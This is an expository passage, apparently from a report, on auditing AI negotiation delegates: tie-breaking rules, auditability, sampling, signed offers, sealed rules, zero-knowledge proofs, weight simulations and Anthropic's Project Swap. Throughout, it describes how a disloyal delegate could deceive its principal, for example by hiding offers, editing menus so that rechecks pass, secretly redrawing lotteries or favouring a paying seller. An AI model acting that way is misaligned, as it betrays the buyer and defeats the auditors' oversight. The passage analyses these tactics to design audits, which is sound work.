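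De Clippel and Rozen also find that some earlier tests were too lenient. If someone picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, each choice on its own looks like picking an unbeaten option. But when all three are available, each is beaten by another, so the supposed rule gives no answer. An auditor should therefore check whether a claimed rule could also choose from menus that never came up. Testing whether a limited set of choices fits *some* two-step procedure is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method. If the principal has filed the actual rule, the auditor only has to run it.

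These problems get worse when the auditor doesn't know which offers the delegate considered. Masatlioglu and colleagues recover some of this information by assuming that removing an ignored option doesn't change which other options the delegate looks at. Under that assumption, a delegate that picks B from a menu, but picks something else once C is removed, must have noticed C and preferred B to it. Perfectly consistent choices contain no such reversals, so the auditor can't distinguish a delegate that weighed every option from one that looked only at the option it took. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can be rewritten as cases of limited attention, so one set of choices may fit several procedures.

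An AI delegate can be tested more thoroughly than a human agent. A principal with access to the system can run it on all 1,013 menus, which are too many for a person to work through. If the system behaves the same way in tests as in real negotiations, the results would show how it chooses from menus that someone else supplies. They wouldn't show which sellers it contacts.

### Deviations that look innocent to each side

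A delegate often sees both sides of a negotiation, while each side sees only its own messages. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, analyse an auctioneer who likewise talks to each bidder privately. They call a deviation from the rules safe if each bidder could have seen the same thing from an honest auctioneer. In a second-price auction, for example, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers $100, wins and pays $99 can't tell whether somebody really bid $99. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer never gains from a safe deviation.

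Akbarpour and Li also describe a middleman who takes a seller's price, quotes a higher one to the buyer and keeps the difference. This fails if the buyer and seller sign the same document, because both see the price. A shared contract doesn't stop a delegate from hiding an offer, though. Suppose the rule is maximin, each deal comes from a different seller, and the delegate hides C and signs B. The buyer sees only A, B, D and E, and B is the correct choice among those. The seller that offered C knows it lost, but may assume that someone made a better offer. The buyer and that seller can detect the breach only by comparing records.

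The number of people who must compare records to catch a deviation depends on the rule. Grigoryan and Möller define a rule's auditability index as the smallest number n such that every deviation can be detected by some group of at most n people. In a first-price auction the index is two, because the winner and a losing bidder who offered more can together expose a wrong result. In a second-price auction it can take everyone, because if the winner is charged $99, only the full set of bids can show that nobody bid that amount. Price-first, centroid weights and maximin are like the first-price auction, because the signed deal and one better offer are enough to prove a deviation. Under minimax regret, the sellers of B and C could pool everything they know and still be unable to tell whether B was the right choice.

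A losing seller is the most obvious party to complain, but to do so it needs to know the rule and the winning terms. Giving it that information conflicts with keeping the buyer's ranking private, which protects the buyer against offers designed around it. A seller that is part of the scheme won't complain. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) examines side deals between an auctioneer and one bidder, in which only the other bidders need an innocent explanation. If all five offers come from a single seller that prefers B to C, there is no other seller who could complain.

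### Checking a sample

A firm with thousands of contracts may recheck only some of them. If 5% of deals break the rule and every menu is complete, checking a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one breach. The auditor has to draw the sample after the deals are done, because otherwise the delegate could follow the rule only in deals likely to be checked. A sample with no breaches doesn't rule out a lower breach rate. If only 1% of deals break the rule, 60 checks have about a 45% chance of finding a breach.

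The calculation fails when the delegate edits the menus. If maximin would pick C, but the delegate deletes C and signs B, a recheck of the edited menu confirms B. The table uses an assumed violation rate of 5% of deals and varies how often the delegate hides a violation by editing the menu.

| Breaches with an edited menu | Deals that fail a recheck | Chance of finding one in 60 deals | Chance of finding one in 300 deals |
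|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 2.5% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 26% | 78% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, checking every contract the firm ever signed would find nothing. Financial auditors know this problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, defines sampling as testing fewer than all the items in an account. The PCAOB warned in older text that some errors have nothing to do with sample size. For example, it said that confirming recorded debts can't be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones.

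The usual way to find omitted offers is to sample sellers rather than contracts. The auditor asks each seller what they offered and looks for those offers in the delegate's files. If 5% of sellers made an offer that the files omit, asking 60 sellers will reveal at least one omission about 95% of the time, as long as they answer honestly.

### Signed offers, sealed rules and proofs

Sellers can make this check easier by signing every offer digitally. The signature shows that the offer came from the seller and that nobody has changed its terms, so the delegate can't invent a competing bid or alter a price. The delegate could still delete a signed offer, so each seller also has to number its offers in sequence and sign the final count, or send a copy of each offer straight to the principal. The log should also record when each offer expired, because the delegate can be excused for accepting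 a worse deal after a better offer has lapsed. Even a perfect log can't show that an offer was sincere, because a seller can validly sign a decoy meant to change which deal minimax regret selects.

The rule needs protection too, or somebody could replace it after seeing the offers. The simplest method is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule before bargaining starts and show the full text to the auditor later. This proves that the rule existed before bargaining started, but not that the delegate used it. It also proves very little if the principal or the delegate published fingerprints of ten different rules and later revealed the one that suited them. Each negotiation should therefore have only one fingerprint, published where the auditor can see that there are no others.

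Sometimes the seller also wants assurance, but the buyer doesn't want to show the seller its rule. Traditionally, they would use a trusted third party. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell how Goethe left the secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. They show how to avoid needing a trusted third party. In their simplest example, a seller commits to a hidden price by writing it in binary and sending one large number for each digit, built from one of two public base numbers depending on whether the digit is 0 or 1. The numbers look random to the buyer. To pass a 0 off as a 1 later, the seller would have to solve a mathematical problem that much of internet security relies on being infeasible.

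When the result is known, the seller sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that the result follows from the committed price and reveals nothing else about that price. Canetti and colleagues prove that this works for any mechanism, and their small examples could run on a smartwatch. Applied to the buyer's delegate, such a proof would show that B follows from the sealed rule and the reported menu, without exposing the weights. It would take the menu and the scores as given, so it would be just as valid if the delegate had reported B's warranty as 41 instead of 30.

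A proof that a particular language model produced the answer "B" establishes only where the answer came from, since the model may have ignored the rule. The final choice should therefore run as a separate, short program that applies the rule, such as maximin, to a list of scores. A proof that this program ran correctly establishes that the delegate followed the rule on that list. An auditor who is allowed to see the inputs doesn't need a proof, because rerunning the program is easier.

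Signed offers, a sealed rule and a proof together cover every step from the logged offers to the contract, but they don't cover offers the delegate never sought. If the delegate never contacts the seller that would have proposed C, there is no message to sign and no gap in the numbering, and the sealed rule correctly picks B. The principal can make part of this problem checkable by listing in advance the sellers the delegate must approach and requiring a signed offer or refusal from each. The delegate could still influence the offers through its requests, for example by asking for a short warranty, so the auditor would want to see the requests as well as the replies. For sellers missing from the list, the evidence must come from outside the negotiation, for instance from a second delegate sent to the same market.

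### Which rules are easiest to check

| Rule | What the auditor needs for a recheck | When one known offer proves a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, price first | The price of every offer, and other terms only for exact ties | It has a better price |
| Centroid weights | Every offer, scored on all issues | It has a higher weighted score |
| Maximin | Every offer, scored on all issues, and the limits on the weights | It has a higher lowest score |
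| Minimax regret | The same as for maximin | It scores higher at every corner, or the best score at each corner is known from elsewhere |
| Lottery | The same as for maximin, with the order of the list and the random number | It dominates the signed deal |

The price-first rule is the easiest to audit. Under the other rules, an auditor who takes the warranty scores from the delegate can check the delegate's arithmetic but not the scores themselves.

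A lottery is the hardest rule to audit if the delegate makes the draw itself, because any of A, B, C and E could be the honest result. Frequencies over many deals provide some evidence. If 100 menus each have four undominated deals, the one most favourable to the seller should win about 25 times, and an honest lottery would produce 40 or more wins in fewer than one audit in a thousand. But in a single contract, the delegate can raise A's chance from 25% to 44% by secretly redrawing once if the first draw isn't A, and this might leave no record.

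The principal can solve this with a public draw by naming in advance a source, such as a national lottery result due after the offers close, and a formula that turns the result into a position on the list. The auditor can then repeat the draw as easily as any other rule. The order of the list must also be fixed, and the list must close before the number appears. If the deals are listed by price and the number points to the second place, the delegate must sign E. But if the delegate can still delete A from the list, it can move B into second place and sign B instead.

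## Simulations of what each rule costs the principal

A tie-breaking rule loses the buyer points whenever it picks a deal other than the buyer's best one. If the buyer's real weights are 0.5 on price, 0.3 on delivery and 0.2 on warranty, C is the best of the five deals, with 65 points. Maximin picks C and loses nothing, centroid weights pick B and lose 3 points, and the price-first rule picks A and loses 12. For a buyer with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ranking of the rules reverses. A is the best deal, with 68 points, so price-first loses nothing, centroid weights lose 2 points and maximin loses 5.5.

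Both buyers gave their delegates the same ranking of issues, so we can't tell from their instructions which rule will get a buyer the better deal. Researchers who study decisions with ranked issues try to find out by testing the rules on thousands of simulated buyers and sets of deals.

### The standard design

Most of these simulations follow the same steps:

1. Draw random scores for every deal on every issue.
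2. Draw a random set of "true" weights and find the deal that scores highest under them.
3. Give the rule the scores and the order of the weights, but not the weights themselves.
4. Compare the rule's choice with the best deal, and repeat.

The hit rate is the share of trials in which the rule picks the best deal. The value loss is how many points its choice falls short of that deal. Some papers average the loss over all trials and others only over the misses, so their figures aren't always comparable.

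The buyer's menu needs no simulation because three issues are few enough for an exact calculation. The table assumes that every weighting consistent with the ranking is equally likely.

| Rule and the deal it picks | Hit rate | Average loss over all buyers | Average loss when it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, price first (A) | 31% | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Centroid weights or minimax regret (B) | 41% | 3.2 | 5.4 |
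| Maximin (C) | 29% | 6.0 | 8.4 |

B is the wrong deal for most of these buyers, but on average it gives them only 3.2 points less than the best deal, which is worth 68.8. A low hit rate can therefore go with a small loss, and a principal should care more about the loss.

All the studies in this section take the menu of deals as given and simulate an honest chooser that sees every deal and applies the rule correctly to accurate scores. The results therefore measure how much the principal loses under a rule when nobody is trying to steer the choice. The losses in the table can also result from dishonesty. If a delegate always signs A because the seller pays it to, these buyers lose 7.1 points on average, the same as with an honest delegate using a price-first rule.

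### Centroid weights against the cautious rules

In decision analysis, weights that a formula derives from a ranking are called surrogate weights. Danielson (2023) writes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that many analysts once believed equal weights worked well enough to make further questions unnecessary. Barron and Barrett (1996) tested rank-based formulas by simulation in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. They found that all the formulas were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and that centroid weights were the most accurate.

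In *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, Sarabando and Dias (2009) extended the comparison to maximin, minimax regret and a "central value" rule, which scores each deal at the midpoint between its worst and best cases. They generated 5,000 random problems for each combination of 5, 10 or 15 issues and between 5 and 50 deals. They drew the scores uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then rescaled them so that the best deal on each issue scored 1 and the worst 0.

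| Rule | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| Centroid weights | 81% |
| Maximin | 67% |
| Minimax regret | 64% |
| Central value | 63% |

Centroid weights' lead over the other three rules grew with the size of the problem. Their hit rate rose slightly with more issues, while the other rules did worse. Every rule did worse with more options, but centroid weights declined the least. When centroid weights missed the best option, they usually came close, and in at least 90% of cases they picked one of the best two.

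In these results, minimax regret did much worse than centroid weights on the larger random menus, though both pick the same deal on the buyer's menu. This doesn't refute the case for either cautious rule, because maximin and minimax regret are meant to limit the damage to the unluckiest buyer, and a hit rate counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by thirty. Sarabando and Dias themselves list as a drawback of centroid weights that the method doesn't show how much the choice might lose.

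They suggest two ways to get that warning, both using a tolerance. The first keeps an option only if no other can beat it by more than the tolerance under any admissible weights. With a tolerance of 10 points out of 100, one or two options passed in 17% to 44% of problems, and those options included the best one more than 90% of the time. On the buyer's menu, no deal passes at 10 points, and only B passes at 20.

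If no option passes, the second test discards any option that has a rival it never leads by more than the tolerance but sometimes trails by more than the tolerance. In the simulations, the test usually removed more than three quarters of the options when the tolerance was 10 points. On the buyer's menu, it leaves only A and C. It discards B because B never leads C by more than 10 points and trails it by 11.7 when all issues count equally. A shortlist like this helps a buyer who will make the final choice personally, but it is much less useful to one who distrusts the delegate, because the delegate would still choose between two deals that differ by up to 30 points.

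All these tests assume exact scores for every deal. In *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, Sarabando and Dias consider a decision maker who can only rank the options on each issue, such as one warranty above another. Their simplest rule spaces the ranked options evenly between 0 and 1 and then applies centroid weights. In their 2009 paper, they report that ranking the scores in this way reduced the hit rate of centroid weights from 76–88% to 70–78%.

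### How the assumed weights decide the winner

Centroid weights had a built-in advantage in these tests. Sarabando and Dias drew the true weights evenly from all those that fit the ranking, which makes a deal's centroid score its average score across the simulated buyers. Choosing the deal with the highest centroid score therefore gives the smallest average loss on every menu that any rule with the same information could achieve. Another rule could have a higher hit rate, but rules with smaller average losses usually have higher hit rates too.

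Results of this kind depend heavily on how the researcher draws the true weights, as Danielson and Ekenberg (2016) argue in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*. They describe two ways a person might hold weights in mind. One person divides 100 points among the issues, so giving more to price leaves less for everything else. Another rates each issue separately, and the ratings become weights only once they are divided by their sum.

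The two methods produce buyers with different priorities, though both sound neutral. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, drew a million sets of weights by each method. With three issues, the shared-total method gave average weights of 61%, 28% and 11%, which are the centroid weights. The separate-ratings method gave 52%, 32% and 15%, because it less often puts one issue far ahead of the others.

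That difference changes the result, even though the menu and the buyer's ranking are the same as before. With separate ratings, C is the best deal for 49% of buyers, B for 40% and A for 11%. The average scores are 63.9 for B, 63.8 for C and 55.1 for A. Maximin now has a higher hit rate than centroid weights and nearly the same average score, while the price-first rule averages almost 9 points less than either.

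Lakmayer and Danielson compared centroid weights with two flatter formulas. Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps, so three issues get 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Sum-reciprocal weights, which Danielson and Ekenberg proposed in 2014, make the weight of the issue in position *k* out of *n* proportional to

1/*k* + (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*

For three issues this gives about 52%, 30% and 17%. The next table shows hit rates from a million simulated decisions per setting. The first figure in each cell is for true weights that share a fixed total, and the second is for separate ratings.

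| Number of issues, and of options | Centroid | Rank-sum | Sum-reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% / 87% | 88% / 89% | 89% / 89% |
| 6 | 85% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 83% / 85% |
| 9 | 84% / 76% | 76% / 87% | 81% / 83% |
| 12 | 83% / 74% | 73% / 88% | 80% / 82% |

Centroid weights perform best in every row when the total is fixed, and rank-sum weights do when the ratings are separate. The gap between them is small with three issues but 10 to 14 points with twelve. Sum-reciprocal weights rarely come first but never do badly, so Lakmayer and Danielson recommend them for a tool whose users might think about weights in either way.

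They also tried discarding simulated buyers whose top weight was far above the second. As this filter became stricter, rank-sum weights did better and centroid weights did worse. A researcher who considers very lopsided weights unrealistic will therefore favour a flatter formula before running any trials.

### Weights from real decision makers

The obvious remedy is to use weights from real people. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* took a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in practice and measured how far each of eight formulas fell from them, using straight-line distance and three other measures. Sum-reciprocal weights came closest on average on all four measures. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did as well on three of them, and rank-sum weights generally came next. Centroid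 weights, which had done well in simulations, did relatively poorly.

This matters for the buyer because the formulas select different deals from the five-deal menu. Sum-reciprocal weights select C, scoring it at 64.3, against 63.0 for B and 54.8 for A. Rank-sum weights and the fixed ratio of 0.716 also select C. Only centroid weights select B. Replacing one standard formula with another can therefore move the buyer to a deal with 10 points less on price and 55 more on warranty.

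The evidence from real weights deserves more trust than a simulation whose assumptions determine its result, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it measures the distance between weights, which isn't the same as value lost. For a buyer with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, sum-reciprocal weights are closer than centroid weights (a distance of 0.12 against 0.17), but they pick C, which is worth 3.5 points less to this buyer than the best deal, B. Whether the closer formula also loses less value depends on the menus that real principals face.

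The second weakness is that elicited weights may not be the true ones, since different ways of asking produce different weights. If the method of asking pulls people's answers towards equality, the flatter formulas will look more accurate than they are. When there are many issues, a principal still has better grounds for using sum-reciprocal weights than centroid weights, because sum-reciprocal weights did well against real weights and both kinds of simulated weights. With three issues, the simulated hit rates are too close to justify preferring either formula.

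In the ratio formula, the best ratio can depend heavily on the number of issues. Lakmayer and Danielson settled on 0.75 as a representative ratio, close to the 0.716 that fitted real weights. That ratio works for nine issues but makes the weights too flat for three. In their simulations with three issues and three options, a ratio of 0.75 found the best option 76% to 82% of the time, compared with 88% to 92% for a ratio of 0.3.

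Also asking the principal how much more important each issue is than the next may be a more useful improvement. Danielson and Ekenberg let people say whether an issue is slightly, clearly or much more important than the next, and count these as gaps of one, two or three steps. If the buyer says that price is much more important than delivery, and delivery only slightly more important than warranty, the sum-reciprocal formula with these gaps gives weights of about 66%, 21% and 13%, and the chosen deal changes from C to B.

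In Lakmayer and Danielson's simulations, this extra information raised the average hit rate of the sum-reciprocal formula from 86% to 93% with three issues, and from 79% to 81% with twelve. But a version of the ratio method that used the gaps scored 54% with twelve issues, compared with 78% for the version that ignored them. The simulated principals reported the gap sizes without error, which real principals may not do. According to Danielson's survey, a 2024 review favoured the sum-reciprocal version when people report gap sizes, but the literature has no generally recommended formula for a plain ranking.

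### When a strict priority order costs little

The lexicographic rule does best when each issue has only two levels, such as whether the seller delivers by Friday. Three such issues give eight possible deals, and the buyer's ranking of the issues leaves only one pair of deals unranked. One deal in that pair is good only on price, and the other is good only on delivery and warranty. The price-first rule can therefore pick the worse deal only when the buyer has to choose between those two.

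Even then, price-first is right for any buyer who puts at least half the weight on price. That covers 75% of buyers if the simulated weights must add up to a fixed total, and 50% if they come from separate ratings. The largest possible loss is 33 points, for a buyer who cares about all three issues equally. With six issues the equivalent loss is 67 points, because the rejected deal can then be better on five issues and worse only on price.

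More generally, a strict order never loses anything on yes-or-no issues if each weight is at least as large as the sum of all lower weights. Both buyers at the start of this section meet that condition, but the first still loses 12 points under the price-first rule because the issues on the real menu have many levels. A leads C by 30 points on price but trails by 40 on delivery and 75 on warranty. This can't happen with yes-or-no issues, where every lead is the same size.

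The principal also loses nothing by using a strict order when one deal dominates all the others. For ranked yes-or-no issues, a deal dominates when it has at least as many good terms as every other deal on the top issue, on the top two together, on the top three, and so on. Manel Baucells, Juan Carrasco and Robin Hogarth analysed this condition, called cumulative dominance, in a 2008 paper on choices with binary attributes. Sarabando and Dias use that analysis to explain why centroid weights did so well. Centroid weights always rank a dominating option above the one it dominates, and the share of dominated options in the simulations rose quickly as the number of options grew.

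For issues with many levels, Lakmayer and Danielson's ratio formula provides a test of the lexicographic rule, although they don't present it as one. A ratio of zero puts all the weight on the top issue, which matches the lexicographic rule except in exact ties, while a ratio of one weights the issues equally, so the ranking has no effect. The table shows the hit rates, again with a fixed total first and separate ratings second.

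| Number of issues, and of options | Top issue only | Equal weights | Sum-reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% / 78% | 66% / 72% | 86% / 87% |
| 6 | 59% / 47% | 54% / 63% | 79% / 85% |
| 9 | 46% / 31% | 47% / 59% | 76% / 84% |

With three issues and a fixed total, looking only at the top issue does as well as the sum-reciprocal formula. With nine issues, it does worse than ignoring the buyer's ranking altogether. So a strict order is a reasonable choice for a contract with few issues, one of which matters far more than the rest, but a poor one for a contract with many. A principal who wants it because it is easy to audit gives up more with each added issue.

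In the same paper, Lakmayer and Danielson tested a rule that picks the option with the highest best case. They report hit rates of 34% with three options and 8% with twelve, about the same as picking at random. This is hard to accept, because the option with the highest best case is usually the one that leads on the top issue, so the rule's hit rates should be close to those in the first column of the table. A fault in the simulation seems more likely than a real weakness that large.

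### Finding a deal that suits both sides

The studies described so far concern one person choosing from a list. Sarabando and Dias (2012), in *Comparison of decision rules to mediate negotiations with incomplete information*, simulate a mediator that looks for the deal with the highest combined score for two parties with opposite interests on every issue. Both parties rank the issues, and the mediator turns each ranking into centroid weights. In one version, the mediator also knows each party's exact scores for the possible terms, while in another it knows only how each party ranks the terms and spaces the scores evenly.

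The table converts the losses to a scale on which each party's score runs from 0 to 100, so the combined score runs from 0 to 200. The losses are averages over the misses only.

| Issues × levels per issue | Possible deals | Hit rate, exact scores | Hit rate, ranked scores | Loss on a miss, exact scores | Loss on a miss, ranked scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 47% | 26% | 10.0 | 17.5 |
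| 3 × 5 | 125 | 40% | 17% | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| 5 × 3 | 243 | 38% | 16% | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 × 5 | 3,125 | 13% | 5% | 14.7 | 19.6 |

The hit rates are much lower than in the earlier studies, partly because the mediator chooses from every possible combination of terms. With 3,125 possible deals, picking at random would find the best one 0.03% of the time. The average losses are modest, but even with exact scores, the largest loss in a 3 × 3 negotiation was 86 points out of 200. A firm that signs hundreds of contracts can tolerate a loss that large because its overall results will be close to the average, but a buyer who signs only one might not be able to.

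Asking each party to rank the gaps between levels recovered about half of the lost hit rate. A party might say, for instance, that going from one year of warranty to two matters more than going from two to three. These rankings raised the hit rate from 26% to 37% in the smallest negotiation and from 5% to 9% in the largest. When the mediator instead tried to give each side a similar share of its best possible gain, the hit rate with exact scores fell to 1.4% in the largest negotiation. These figures measure the joint result, so they don't show how much either party loses alone.

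A mediator can also learn about preferences from the bargaining itself. Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera (2012), in *Mediation with Incomplete Information*, assume that negotiators start with their favourite offers and then concede. If so, each side prefers its own earlier offers to its later ones, and prefers a tentative compromise to anything the other side has offered. Each comparison rules out some weights. The mediator can then look for deals that both sides would prefer under all the remaining weights, estimate one likely set of weights, or compare how much of the remaining range favours each deal.

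One comparison can greatly reduce the delegate's freedom to choose. If the buyer first proposes B and later concedes C, it presumably prefers B to C. B then scores at least as high as C under every weighting that fits both this preference and the ranking, so B dominates C and the delegate may no longer choose C. But this inference works only if the buyer made the offers. Offers made by the delegate reveal how the delegate ranks deals, which is what the buyer wants to check.

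### Agents that negotiate from partial preferences

Another group of studies compares the bargaining results of software agents that have incomplete preferences with those of agents that have full utility functions. The incomplete preferences take the form of a CP-net, a diagram of conditional preferences. For example, someone might prefer Turkey to France for a summer holiday but France to Turkey in winter. Each preference applies only when everything else is equal. One deal is better than another if a series of improvements, each changing a single feature, leads from the second deal to the first. If no such series exists in either direction, the CP-net leaves the pair unranked.

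An agent needs a full ranking to decide what to offer next, so it has to complete the CP-net. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2013), in *Heuristic-Based Approaches for CP-Nets in Negotiation*, compared two methods in a small apartment-rental negotiation. The depth method counts the steps in the longest chain of improvements from the worst deal to the deal in question. The Borda method lists the full rankings that agree with the CP-net and averages each deal's position in them, much as centroid weights average over all admissible weightings. It works on groups of at most ten deals to keep the computation manageable.

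The simulations covered three CP-nets, with four full utility functions for each and 50 different opponents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Borda method averaged 0.86 to 0.88, the depth method 0.83 to 0.86, and agents with full utilities 0.86 to 0.89. For one CP-net, the Borda agent scored slightly higher than the fully informed one. An agent that knows the right ranking can still miss the best deal because the result depends on how the opponent responds to each offer.

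A larger experiment used the holiday preferences of ten students and academics, with 216 possible deals. In *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (2014), Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues asked each person for both a CP-net and a full utility function consistent with it. People found the CP-net easier to provide. Each person's agent then negotiated 100 times, conceding step by step from its favourite deal against an opponent that made random offers above a threshold. The agents had access only to the preferences assigned to them, and the full utility function was used to score every result.

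| What the agent used | Average utility | Lowest utility in 1,000 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Full utility function | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| CP-net with the depth method | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| CP-net with random scores that respect it | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Random scores with no preferences | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The depth method did at least as well as the full utility function in 58% of negotiations, and reached agreement in 24 rounds on average instead of 43. A second test, a party-planning negotiation with 768 possible deals, gave similar results. Agents with full utilities averaged between 0.88 and 0.94, and the depth method trailed them by at most about 0.02.

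One person's agent did noticeably worse with the depth method, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.91 with full utilities. Nobody else lost more than 0.02. This person's CP-net contained the least information of the ten, with a single dependency between issues. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an agent can lose more utility when its instructions are vaguer.

The design also made the task easier than it might be in practice. The utility functions had to make each issue outweigh all the issues whose preferences depend on it, which produces steep trade-offs that suit a simple ordering. The opponent's random offers also often gave the agent a good deal regardless of what it knew. Even an agent with no preferences averaged 0.82.

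The third row of the table is the most relevant to slack. Those agents completed the CP-net with random numbers, constrained only by its stated preferences, and lost just 0.02 on average. Cai, Zhan and Jiang, in *Completion of User Preference based on CP-nets in Automated Negotiation*, adopt this random method for CP-nets that their software learns from a user's partial comparisons. They accept that it orders the unranked pairs unstably, but judge the overall effect to be small. That is fair for an honest agent, whose random errors favour no one in particular. A disloyal agent would instead search the possible completions for one that ranks the seller's favourite deal first, and the average over random completions is a poor guide to how much the principal would then lose.

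## Studies of how well stated priorities match what people want

The simulated delegates all started with the correct order of issues. A real delegate gets that order from an interview or a form, and if the order is wrong, the delegate can pick the wrong deal even when it applies the rule honestly. The table shows which of the five deals each rule selects for every order the delegate might record.

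| Recorded order | Lexicographic | Centroid weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty (correct) | A | B | C | B |
| Price, warranty, delivery | A | C | C | B |
| Delivery, price, warranty | B | B | C | C |
| Delivery, warranty, price | B | C | C | C |
| Warranty, price, delivery | C | C | C | C |
| Warranty, delivery, price | C | C | C | C |

Maximin picks C for every priority order. C scores at least 60 on every issue, so its weighted average is at least 60 under any weights. Every order allows equal weights, and no other deal reaches 60 under those. With a different menu of deals, maximin's choice might depend on the stated order.

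Ranking a buyer's priorities in the wrong order can even help the buyer. A buyer with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 values A at 53 points and B at 62, so under the lexicographic rule this buyer gains 9 points if the delegate mistakenly puts delivery first. This can happen because the buyer cares most about price but also cares about other things.

### A five-minute chat about books

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each employee talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then a Claude delegate traded books on their behalf. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news report, reports 201 participants.

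The participants also ranked ten books themselves, which gave Anthropic something to check the delegates against. The delegate's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the delegate got about 27 right instead of 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it is, but it leaves a lot of room for disappointment. If people's liking for the books and the delegate's estimates both follow a bell curve, the share of matching pairs is

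1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation between the two. A share of 61% implies a correlation of about 0.34. A delegate that picked its top book out of the ten would then deliver about a third of the gain, over a random book, that the person's real favourite would bring.

The delegates traded well. The market fell short mainly because the delegates lacked information about their participants, and less because of poor trading. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

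According to Clubic, half the AI delegates were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Even so, ruthlessness gained only 0.02 on a scale that Realtid's Swedish report, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes as running from 0 to 1. Using Opus, the stronger model, instead of the cheaper Haiku gained 0.12.

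Clubic goes too far in concluding that users gain more by choosing a powerful model than by writing careful instructions. The instructions in this comparison covered how the delegate should treat other traders, not what the person it represented wanted, and the finding about missing information suggests that instructions about what the person wants matter a good deal.

The scores also come from Claude's ranking of the books. A delegate could therefore score well by getting a book that Claude ranked highly but its person would not love. If the score falls by the same amount with each rank and the 0.34 correlation holds, the person would get only about a third of the 0.12 gain, or 0.04.

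Anthropic's staff are probably better than most people at telling Claude what it needs to know, and they had very little to lose from a bad trade. A firm buying machinery has more at stake, but it can describe its needs in dates and dollars, which is harder to do with a taste in novels. The 61% figure could therefore be too high or too low for business deals. It is also not direct evidence about priority orders, because the participants ranked whole books and not the qualities they look for in one.

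Realtid reports that the researchers suggest certifying AI agents, the way regulators license brokers, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. The ten-book ranking is a good model for such a test. A buyer could rank a few sample contracts before bargaining starts, and the principal's staff could compare that ranking with the one the rule produces.

### Turning a description into scores

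People make mistakes of this kind even when they have a principal's preferences in front of them. In two university experiments in 2015 and 2016, students from Europe, Canada, China and Taiwan used Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, to negotiate a contract as agents for either a musician or a broadcasting company. The contract's four issues were the number of concerts, the number of songs, royalties and a signing bonus, which together allowed 240 possible deals.

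The main analysis covers the musician's agents, 174 in the first experiment and 161 in the second. Each student read a description of the musician's priorities, illustrated with circles in the first experiment and bars in the second. The student then divided 100 points among the issues and scored the options within each.

The researchers first checked five rankings per student, one for the issues and one for the options within each issue. In each experiment, 22% of students got all five right and about 7% got none right. The ranking of the issues, which is what a tie-breaking rule would use, was the one students got right least often, at 34.5% in the first experiment and 28% in the second.

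Two features of the exercise made that ranking harder. The musician cared equally about the top two issues, so a student who scored them even one point apart made an error. The scoring screen also listed the last two issues in a different order from the description, which some students may not have noticed. A better form would probably produce fewer errors. But real principals also value some issues equally, and a lexicographic rule can't represent that because it has to rank one above the other.

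A second measure counted misallocated points. If the musician gives royalties 30 points and the student gives them 40, taking the extra 10 from songs, the error is 20 points. Mistakes in scoring the options add to the error. Students with the right rankings also misallocated fewer points.

These errors affected how the students understood the bargaining. In the first experiment, the researchers used the circles' areas as the correct weights to check whether students could identify moves as concessions, retreats or neither. Students with at most one wrong ranking identified 93% of moves correctly, compared with 83% for students with two or three. Students with more than one wrong ranking typically misjudged the value of an offer by 10% or more.

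The effect on the signed contracts was weaker. Accurate students tended to get deals worth more to the musician, but most of the differences between groups were not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the counterpart also had a say in the deal. Five of the 240 possible deals also accounted for at least half of all agreements in each experiment.

An earlier Inspire experiment shows the size of the errors more clearly. Agents who received words and pictures but no numbers valued the final deal the same as their principals did on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 15.45 points. An agent therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of misvaluing any one contract by more than 15 points.

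Because honest errors average zero, a principal may be able to tell carelessness from disloyalty by scoring 100 signed deals itself. Honest errors should leave the average gap within about 3 points of zero. A consistent lean of 5 points towards sellers would stand out, though it might come from a badly worded form.

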